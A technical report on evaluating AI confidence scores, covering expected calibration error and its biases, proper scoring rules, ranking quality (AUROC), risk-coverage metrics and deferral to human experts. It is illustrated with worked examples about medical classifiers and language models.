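# Measuring calibration and deferral quality: expected calibration error, proper scoring rules and risk-coverage metrics

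## Confidence, calibration, ranking and deferral

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each prediction, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A hospital's image classifier might label a scan "no fracture" with a confidence of 0.93. The hospital can then let the classifier act alone on scans with high scores and send the others to a radiologist. How safe this is depends on the scores, because a wrong label with a high score goes into the patient's record without a radiologist seeing the scan. To measure calibration and deferral quality, an evaluator takes cases with known answers and checks whether the scores match how often the predictions are right, and whether the errors fall among the cases that a person will see.

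Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and in 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call Chow's work pioneering. Interest in calibration rose sharply after 2017, when Guo and colleagues showed that accurate deep neural networks were often badly calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics and estimates that about ten new ones have appeared each year since 2017.

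### Where confidence scores come from

An image or text classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1 over the possible classes. The largest probability often serves as the confidence score, as *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) notes. If the probabilities are 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7. The softmax does not guarantee that labels predicted with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, describes one way a large network becomes overconfident. Once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

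A language model's answers do not come from a short list of classes, so its confidence score needs another source. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods into four groups: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal states.

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers, so evaluators often take the geometric mean instead. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_m$ has confidence

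$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \ell_i\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.32 and their geometric mean is 0.69. Both figures describe the wording more than the claim, because a model can spread its probability over many phrasings of one answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A variant called P(True) comes closer to measuring confidence in the claim. The evaluator shows the model the question with its proposed answer and reads the probability of the word "True".

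A simpler method is to prompt the model for the probability that its answer is correct and use the number it gives as the confidence score. According to Lin and colleagues, these percentages tend to be high and round. They also change with the wording of the prompt.

To measure agreement, the evaluator asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence score, so 7 matching replies out of 10 give 0.7. If the replies are free text, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing. The method can't detect a consistent mistake, because a model that repeats one in every reply scores 1.0.

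Finally, a probe is a small separate classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the answer is right. It needs training examples with known answers and may not carry over to other tasks. Lin and colleagues found no paper among the 120 in their core collection that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions still works on long sequences of tool use. Their comparison of the access and computation each method needs is roughly as follows.

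| Source of the score | What the evaluator needs | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | One run of the model |
| Stated percentage | The text of the reply | One run |
| Agreement among replies | The text of the replies | One run per reply |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | About one run |

A 0.7 from agreement and a 0.7 from a softmax have nothing in common except the numeral until someone compares both with outcomes.

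### Calibration

A score is calibrated when it agrees with observed accuracy. Let $X$ be the input and $f(X)$ the confidence score, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration then means

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$$

for every score that occurs. The left side is the average of $Y$ over all cases with the same score, which is simply the share of them that are right. Lane gives the example of ten cases with a score of 0.7, of which seven are right. A single case cannot show this. A prediction with a score of 0.7 turns out either right, and 0.3 away from its score, or wrong, and 0.7 away.

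In practice, a system's confidence differs from its accuracy. True calibration error is the average size of this gap across the whole population, $\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\big|$. An evaluator with a finite test set can only estimate it, usually with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. A system is overconfident if its confidence scores are higher than its accuracy and underconfident if they are lower.

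Because the definition averages over everyone with the same score, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time for adults and 70% for children, and the two groups are the same size. The score is calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but it overstates accuracy on the children's ward. Lane describes a diagram that splits each bin into two groups to show such differences, though it requires the input data as well as the scores.

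The definition also assumes a clear unit that is right or wrong. This unit is harder to identify for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Multiplying calibrated scores for the steps may not give a calibrated score for the task. In a counterexample from Lin and colleagues, two steps both succeed only when the same fair coin lands heads. A score of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, but the product is 0.25, while the task's actual chance of success is 0.5. If the second step succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. An evaluator must therefore first decide whether deferral applies to a step or to the whole task, and then check the score for that unit directly.

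### The top answer and the whole probability vector

A classifier with several classes produces a vector of probabilities, and the definition above looks only at the largest of them. The stricter version covers all $k$ classes at once. If $C$ is the true class and $p(X)$ the vector, it requires that

$$\Pr(C = i \mid p(X) = p) = p_i \quad \text{for every class } i$$

The difference matters when a less likely class is the dangerous one. Imagine 100 patients for whom a classifier outputs 0.70 for "harmless", 0.20 for "infection" and 0.10 for "cancer". If 70 of them have something harmless, 5 an infection and 25 cancer, the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that refers anyone with a cancer probability above 0.15 would refer none of the 25 with cancer. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) argued for judging the full vector, and Lane sees the need mainly in safety-critical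 applications, where the right action can depend on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

Class-wise calibration lies between the two and checks each class separately against all the rest. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that the three versions are equivalent for two classes but differ for more. In its small example, every class passes the separate check, but the top answers are miscalibrated. Of 20 cases with confidence 0.6, 12 are right, as calibration requires, but of another 20 with confidence 0.4, 7 are right instead of the required 8.

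Most evaluators measure calibration only for the top answer, partly because they lack data. The usual estimate needs enough cases with similar scores, and cases with similar score vectors become scarce as the number of classes grows. *V-ECE* (2026) cites this scarcity as the reason. Measuring only the top answer is normally right for a system that either acts on that answer or hands the case over. It is inadequate when the decision depends on one of the other classes, as with the cancer patients.

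### Two models with the same accuracy

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 1,000 cases, and each is right on 800.

- Model A gives every case a confidence of 0.80.
- Model B gives its 800 right answers 0.99 and its 200 wrong answers 0.91.

Model A gives every answer a score of 0.80, and 80% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated. But because right and wrong answers have the same score, the scores can't be used to find the 200 errors. Model B is overconfident because all its scores are above 0.9 while a fifth of its answers are wrong. It still ranks its answers perfectly, since every wrong answer has a lower score than every right one.

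This second property, ranking quality, is how well the scores put correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever their numerical values. Many authors call it "discrimination". The common measure is failure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as a count over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a tie earns half credit. A score unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

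Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores after training to match observed accuracy, can fix Model B's scores. Using a sample with known answers, an evaluator would find that predictions at 0.99 are always right and predictions at 0.91 are always wrong, and could replace the two scores with 1 and 0. For Model A, recalibration can only replace one constant score with another. If such a sample is available and new cases resemble it, Model B is the better basis for deferral, even though its raw scores are further from observed accuracy.

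Model A is an extreme case, but milder cases occur in real data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested probes that estimate the chance of a rare event in open-weight language models, roughly a clash between facts from different dates. The estimates were close to the low base rate, with an ECE below 0.02, but the AUROC was only between 0.47 and 0.66. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports datasets on which a model is about as confident in its wrong predictions as in its right ones. A system can also be both poorly calibrated and poor at ranking. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were generally overconfident, and their scores did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence also depended on who gave the answer. For one cluster of wrong answers, it was close to 0 when the user supplied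 the answer and as high as 60% when the model did.

A well-calibrated model can still have to withhold many right answers to avoid errors if its confidence scores rank answers poorly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Some of the reviewed results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the AUROC range may be out of date. The simulated losses also depend on the assumed spread of the scores.

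### From a score to a decision

The system acts by itself on every case whose score reaches a threshold and rejects the others. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of all cases on which the system acts, and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. It defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction that the system accepted, so that nobody received an alert. Generalized risk is the share of all cases, including rejected ones, that are silent failures.

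Suppose a classifier accepts 150 of 200 scans and gets 6 of those 150 wrong. Its coverage is 75%. Its selective risk is 6 out of 150, or 4%, and its generalized risk is 6 out of 200, or 3%. Selective risk applies to a patient whose scan the classifier has already accepted, while generalized risk applies to a new patient, before anyone knows whether the classifier will accept the scan.

A threshold can work well even if the scores are not probabilities. Franc and colleagues proved that if the scores rank cases by expected risk, a threshold with random choice among ties at the boundary gives the lowest selective risk for any required coverage. A threshold of 0.95 rejects exactly the 200 errors with Model B, whereas every threshold accepts either all 1,000 cases or none with Model A.

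Calibration matters again when someone reads the scores as probabilities, for instance to set the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a referral. A manager who can tolerate a one-in-ten chance of error on any case might set the threshold at 0.90. Model B would then act on every case, and all 200 of its errors would be silent failures.

### Abstention and deferral

A model abstains when it declines to answer, though the case still needs an outcome. It defers when it passes the case to a person or another system. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) explains that in research on abstention, called "learning to reject", the designer sets the penalty for abstaining in advance, whereas "learning to defer" adapts the system to the particular human who will take over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) similarly distinguishes deferral by making the performance of the fallback, usually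 a human expert, an explicit part of the model.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, write a deferring system as three functions: a model $f$, a human expert $h$, and a policy $g$ that decides which of them answers. In one of their examples, a platform moderates most posts automatically and leaves a small share to staff. When the policy defers, the staff member's answer becomes the system's answer. If that answer is wrong, selective risk does not count the error, because it covers only the cases the model answered.

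The expert also affects which cases the system should defer. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, the system should defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. These are not always the cases where the model is least certain. On badly blurred scans, the model might be right 60% of the time and the radiologist 55%, so a referral wastes time and lowers accuracy. On another kind of scan, the model might reach 90% and the radiologist 99%, so a referral could be worthwhile even though the model is more confident. A confidence score describes only the model, but the deferral decision also depends on how well the expert would do on the same case.

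A system that converses with a user can also ask a clarifying question instead of deferring. Lin and colleagues recommend doing so when the request is ambiguous, and searching documents or deferring when the model lacks a fact. A single low confidence score does not distinguish between ambiguity and a missing fact.

### The order of work

An evaluator normally checks calibration first, to see whether the confidence scores can be read as probabilities. The evaluator then scores those probabilities with a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The result reflects both Model A's weakness and Model B's. The part of the result that remains after perfect recalibration, called the refinement, is low when the confidence scores separate right from wrong cases. Finally, the evaluator plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds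 to draw the risk-coverage curve, and someone has to choose one threshold from it.

The earlier measurements leave out the person who receives the deferred cases, so the evaluator now measures the errors and workload of the person and system together. Ordinary test cases also resemble the training data, but the system will meet cases that don't. The evaluator therefore also tests it on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind not represented in the training data, and on questions without an answer, where a language model should abstain. Finally, the evaluator compares the test results with records of the system in use to see whether better scores coincided with fewer silent failures.

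## Computing expected calibration error, and how it misleads

An evaluator cannot observe the accuracy at each exact score, because most scores from a neural network, such as 0.8137, occur only once in a test set. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore pools cases with similar scores. Naeini and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and most evaluators follow the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017):

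1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width.
2. Put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence score. A score on a boundary goes into the lower bin.
3. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and take the size of the gap between them.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

If $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ their number and $n$ the number of all predictions, then

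$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, which was still the most popular choice when Roelofs, Cain and colleagues published *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on forecasts of real events, uses ten bins and replaces accuracy with the share of forecast events that happened.

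Papers use "ECE" for different quantities, which can cause confusion. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses it for the true error in the whole population and calls the estimate "Binning ECE". Roelofs and colleagues use "ECE" for the estimate, as this report does, but prefer to expand it as "estimated calibration error".

### The two models

All 1,000 of Model A's cases have a confidence of 0.80, so they share a bin. Their accuracy is also 0.80, so the ECE is 0 with either ten or twenty bins.

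Model B gives 0.99 to its 800 right answers and 0.91 to its 200 wrong ones. With ten bins, all of these scores fall between 0.9 and 1.0. The mean confidence is $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.91 = 0.974$ and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.174. With twenty bins, the wrong answers fall between 0.90 and 0.95 and the right ones between 0.95 and 1.00. The gaps are 0.91 and 0.01, and the ECE is

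$$0.2 \times 0.91 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.190$$

This is also the true calibration error on these cases, since each bin now holds a single score. The ten-bin figure is lower because Model B is slightly underconfident on its right answers, which offsets a little of its overconfidence on the wrong ones. With either number of bins, an evaluator choosing by ECE would pick Model A, whose scores cannot be used to identify any of its errors.

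### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. (Wang reverses these two readings.) ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

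Guo and colleagues drew diagrams for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For a five-layer network with a 1990s design, the bars stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

In some diagrams, each marker is at the centre of its bin. Model A's marker would then be at a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.80, as if the model were underconfident. Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence, and adds error bars to show the uncertainty in the bin's accuracy. Without them, a bin with three cases looks the same as a bin with 3,000. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidence scores above each diagram, which also shows where the cases are concentrated.

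The number of bins also affects the diagram. With ten bins, Model B's diagram has a single point at (0.974, 0.80), which looks like ordinary overconfidence. With twenty, it has one point at (0.91, 0) and another at (0.99, 1.00), which shows that the wrong answers are the ones with lower confidence.

### Noise raises the ECE of a calibrated model

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and all its scores are close to 0.8. An evaluator sorts 200 test cases by score into ten bins of 20. On average, 16 of the 20 predictions in a bin are right, but the actual count might be 14 in one bin and 18 in another. Both bins have a gap of about 0.10. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the two do not cancel.

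The expected gap follows from the spread of a bin's accuracy. If a bin has $k$ cases and each is right with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.089$$

The accuracy is roughly normally distributed, and the mean absolute deviation of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about 0.071 (0.070 by an exact binomial calculation). This gap is the same in every bin, so the expected ECE is also 0.071, although the true error is 0. With 20,000 cases, each bin has 2,000 and the expected ECE falls to 0.007.

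For $n$ cases in $M$ equally full bins, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}$$

Halving the bias takes four times as many cases or a quarter of the bins. For $p = 0.8$, a perfectly calibrated model can expect these values:

| Test cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
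| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A hospital that tests a classifier on 200 scans and finds an ECE of 0.07 can't tell from that number whether the classifier is miscalibrated. It also can't compare the result with an ECE of 0.02 from a benchmark of 20,000 images, because the difference may be entirely due to sample size.

*V-ECE* attributes the bias to using the same cases twice, first to estimate each bin's accuracy and then to measure the gap. Squaring the gaps does not remove the bias. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derived the exact expected value of the squared version for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1. With $M$ equal-width bins and $n$ cases, it is close to $M/(6n)$. For ten bins and 200 cases that is 0.0083, and the square root, which is on the same scale as ECE, is about 0.09.

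### Opposite errors in the same bin cancel

Binning can also make the error look too small. Suppose half of a model's cases have a score of 0.91 and are always right, while the other half have a score of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. With ten bins, all the cases share one bin. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. But each score differs from the accuracy at that score by 0.09, so the true calibration error is 0.09.

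This would matter for deferral, because a system that acted only on scores above 0.95 would defer the cases it always gets right and keep the ones with a 10% error rate. Its selective risk would be twice the 5% error rate it would have without deferring. Twenty bins would separate the two scores and give the correct ECE of 0.09, but the evaluator would have no reason to suspect that more bins were needed.

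Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true error, because averaging the gaps within a bin can cancel them but cannot enlarge them. They also showed that for any fixed set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In that case, the model's predictions within every bin are too low half the time and too high half the time.

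They then looked for the effect in real models. They recalibrated an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 20,000 images to recalibrate it, another 5,000 to set the bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. They concluded that published figures understate the true error. However, more bins also mean more noise, so part of the rise may be noise rather than hidden miscalibration.

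### Binning bias and statistical bias

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both effects into one formula. Binning bias is the difference between the true error and the error that would remain after binning with unlimited data. Statistical bias is the difference between this binned error and the ECE from a finite sample. They assume that a small change in confidence cannot change accuracy by more than $L$ times as much. With $M$ equal-width bins and $n$ cases, the expected distance between ECE and the true error is then at most

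$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}$$

As the evaluator adds bins, the $(1+L)/M$ term, which bounds the binning bias, shrinks, while the square-root term, which bounds the statistical bias, grows. The number of bins that minimizes their sum grows with the cube root of the number of test cases. With eight times as many test cases, that number only doubles, and the minimum bound halves.

The formula is more useful for showing this relationship than for the number it gives. For $L = 1$ and 1,000 cases, the best number of bins is about 23, and the bound is still 0.27, much larger than most reported ECEs. On average, statistical bias pushes ECE above the binned error, while binning bias puts the binned error below the true error. ECE can therefore be above or below the true error.

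Without an assumption like Futami and Fujisawa's, no method can reliably estimate calibration error at any sample size. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem that shows this, and two hypothetical models illustrate why. Both models give many different scores, all close to 0.5. In the first, every prediction has a 50% chance of being right. In the second, predictions with exactly the same score are either all right or all wrong, and the right and wrong scores are finely mixed in no visible order. The squared calibration error is close to 0 for the first model and close to 0.25 for the second. If no score occurs twice in the test set, data from the two models look the same, so any estimate must be off by about 0.125 or more for at least one of them. Chatterjee and Barber consider such patterns pathological, since the calibration errors of ordinary classifiers usually vary smoothly with the score.

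### Measuring the bias when the true error is known

The theory does not establish how large the bias is for realistic models, so Roelofs and colleagues measured it in simulations. They chose a distribution of confidence scores and a curve giving the accuracy at each score, which together determine the true calibration error. They then drew artificial test sets, computed the ECE of each, and compared the average with the true value.

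To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the distributions and curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, which came from four network designs trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They used 15 bins and squared the gaps, which gives more weight to badly calibrated predictions. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets for each estimate of the bias.

The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. ECE cannot be negative, so when the true gap is 0, noise can only raise it. If the true gap in a bin is 0.20, noise makes the measured gap too large about as often as too small, so the errors mostly cancel. Even with 5,000 cases, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be about 2 percentage points too high. With 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could mean a true calibration error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

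Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how many cases an evaluator needs to detect miscalibration while raising a false alarm for only 5% of calibrated models. Detecting a true error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10 points for the test to detect it reliably. Many specialised test sets, for instance in medicine, are this small.

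They then tested whether the bias leads to wrong decisions by comparing three ways of recalibrating the scores of each of the ten classifiers. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, isotonic regression fits a rising step function, and temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. Choosing by binned ECE led to the same method as choosing by the true error for 3 of the 10 classifiers. Choosing by their alternative estimate, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence, did so for 7. A random choice would match for about 3 on average.

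The comparison covered only ten models, and its "true" error was itself estimated from fitted curves. All of those curves rise with confidence, as the alternative estimator assumes, so the comparison may be biased towards that estimator. The networks are also old, and Lane cites evidence that some later designs are among the best calibrated. ECE is no safer to use on those designs, because its upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models.

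### The choice of bins and norm

Equal-width bins suit evenly spread scores, but most classifiers give most of their predictions a high score. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, observed that one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE. Giving every bin the same number of cases instead makes the bins narrow where scores are dense and leaves none nearly empty. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, these equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width ones. Nixon and colleagues found that equal-count bins also gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods as the number of bins changed from 10 to 50.

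No fixed number of bins works for every model. Chatterjee and Barber tested four pretrained classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Their reference was a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. With ten bins, the estimates were close to the reference for two of the classifiers but not for the other two. Using one bin for every 20 reviews, so that the number of bins grew with the sample, gave estimates that were too high at every sample size.

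Authors also combine the gaps in different ways, called norms. ECE takes their average (the L1 norm). Many papers, including those of Kumar and Roelofs, take the root mean square (the L2 norm), which gives large gaps more weight. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, and Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. For Model B, the three measures agree with ten bins but differ widely with twenty.

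| Measure for Model B | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (ECE) | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| Root mean square gap | 0.174 | 0.407 |
| Largest gap (MCE) | 0.174 | 0.910 |

The norm can change which of two models looks better. A model that is off by 0.05 on every case has an average gap and a root mean square gap of 0.05. A second model that is off by 0.40 on a tenth of its cases and exact on the rest has an average gap of 0.04 but a root mean square gap of 0.13. The second model has the lower ECE, although its errors might all fall on one kind of patient.

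Nixon and colleagues measured how much such choices change the ranking of models. They ranked ten networks of the same design under many versions of calibration error and computed the rank correlation between the versions, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations were between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another therefore means little without the number and type of bins, the norm and the number of test cases.

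### A tiny change in the scores can cause a large change in ECE

Suppose an update to Model A raises the score of its 800 right answers from 0.800 to 0.801 and leaves its 200 wrong answers at 0.800. With ten bins, the right answers move up into the next bin. The wrong answers now have a bin to themselves, with an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.800. The right answers have an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.199. The ECE jumps from 0 to

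$$0.2 \times 0.800 + 0.8 \times 0.199 = 0.319$$

With eight bins, all the scores would still share the bin from 0.750 to 0.875, and the ECE would be 0.0008.

After the update, every exact score is either always right or always wrong, so the true calibration error is 0.319, even though the eight-bin value may look more sensible. The jump comes from the definition of calibration error, so better estimation cannot remove it. Chatterjee and Barber mention another measure without this problem, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated set of scores, which is below 0.001 here. The update also made Model A far more useful, because a threshold between 0.800 and 0.801 now defers all 200 errors and nothing else.

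Bin boundaries also make ECE jump, even where the true error barely changes. Suppose a language model states its confidence in round percentages such as 75, 80 and 85. With ten bins, answers given at 80% confidence share a bin with those at 75% if the software puts boundary scores in the lower bin, and with those at 85% if it puts them in the upper one. Two evaluators whose software treats boundaries differently can therefore get different ECEs from the same answers.

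### A constant score can have an ECE of 0

Like Model A's original scores, any constant score equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of 0. Developers could therefore reduce Model B's ECE from 0.174 to 0 by replacing all its scores with its overall accuracy of 0.80, but they would lose the perfect ranking that made the scores useful for deferral. Recalibration methods used in practice are less drastic, but those that merge scores into a few values also lose some of the ranking.

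*Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* attributes the weakness to the fact that calibration errors are not proper scores and leave out refinement. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the calibration error to an acceptable level and then minimising the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and refinement.

### Other classes and subgroups

The usual ECE measures calibration only for the top answer. It is therefore 0 for the earlier classifier, which gave 100 patients a cancer probability of 0.10 when 25 of them had cancer. Class-wise ECE, whose formula Wang gives, applies the binned calculation to each class separately and averages the results. For those patients, the gaps are 0 for "harmless" and 0.15 each for "infection" and "cancer", so class-wise ECE is 0.10.

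The choice between pooled and class-wise error can change which recalibration method looks better. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, once with all classes together and once with separate bins for each class. The pooled method had a much lower ordinary ECE (0.015 against 0.083), but the separate method had a lower class-wise error (0.156 against 0.181), so each method did better on the measure that matched its design.

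Class-wise averages can also mislead when there are many classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives most of them a probability near 0 for any one image, and these tiny, nearly correct values can dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01. Kumar and colleagues instead let the evaluator weight each class by its importance, so a hospital could give cancer more weight than a harmless finding.

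Pooling patients or hospitals hides errors in the same way as pooling classes. In the earlier example of adults and children, the pooled ECE is 0, but the ECE within each group is 0.10. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which tests a classifier of tissue images from several medical centres, computes calibration separately for each held-out part of the data and averages the results. Its stated reason is that pooling parts with different cancer rates would let overestimates and underestimates cancel.

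Measuring ECE separately for each group takes far more data, because each group has to be large enough by itself. Suppose an evaluator splits 2,000 cases evenly among ten hospitals, so that each has 200. With ten equally full bins and scores near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 at each hospital, compared with 0.02 for the pooled cases.

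## Estimating calibration error more accurately

An evaluator with 200 cases from each hospital often can't collect 20,000 more, so statisticians have looked for estimates that are more accurate with small samples. Some correct the binned formula, while others avoid bins by comparing neighbouring cases, smoothing the errors, or fitting a recalibration method and measuring how much it helps.

No formula gives an unbiased estimate of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *V-ECE* proves this for a model that always gives a score of 0.5. The expected value of any estimate from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in the true accuracy, but the distance between that accuracy and 0.5 has a kink at 0.5, and polynomials have no kinks. The squared distance has no kink, which helps explain why several of the methods below estimate squared error.

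### Correcting the bins

The cheapest improvement is to switch to equal-count bins. The debiased estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues included in their simulations, goes further and subtracts the part of each squared gap that noise alone would produce:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

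For the calibrated model with scores near 0.8 and 20 cases per bin, a bin with 14 right answers has a squared gap of 0.0100 and a correction of 0.0111, so it contributes −0.0011. A bin with 18 right answers contributes 0.0053, and one with 16 contributes −0.0084. The contributions average to 0 over many bins, whereas the uncorrected squared gaps are never negative and so cannot cancel. If the total is negative, the evaluator reports 0. Otherwise, its square root is on the same scale as ECE. The correction does not fix the problem of opposite errors cancelling inside a bin.

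The monotonic sweep chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins for which it did. Roelofs and colleagues argue that a model trained by maximum likelihood should be more accurate at higher confidence, so any drop in accuracy between bins is probably noise.

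The method fails when accuracy really falls as the score rises. In the earlier example, half of the cases had a score of 0.91 and half had a score of 0.99, and accuracy fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second. The sweep therefore stops at one bin and returns 0, although the true error is 0.09. That pattern may be rare in image classifiers, but the argument from maximum likelihood doesn't apply to percentages that a language model states in words.

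On simulated versions of real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-count bins, but the debiased estimator had the smaller bias for perfectly calibrated models. Both were consistently better than ordinary ECE.

### Comparing neighbouring cases

Chatterjee and Barber proposed an estimator in September 2026 that needs no bins and has no settings to choose. If two cases had exactly the same score $z$ and independent outcomes $Y$ and $Y'$, the average of $(Y-z)(Y'-z)$ would be the squared gap at that score. Exact ties are rare, so the evaluator sorts the cases by score and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

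$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i-z_i)(Y_{i+1}-z_{i+1}), \qquad z_1\le z_2\le\dots\le z_n$$

For a calibrated model with scores near 0.8, the error is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Two right neighbours give a product of 0.04 (64% of pairs), a mixed pair gives −0.16 (32%), and two wrong neighbours give 0.64 (4%). The mean product is 0, which is correct for a calibrated model. If the same model gave scores near 0.9, the mean product would be 0.01, the square of its 0.10 gap. The method also gives the correct result, 0.0081 or $0.09^2$, for the example where the sweep fails, if the scores within each half differ slightly.

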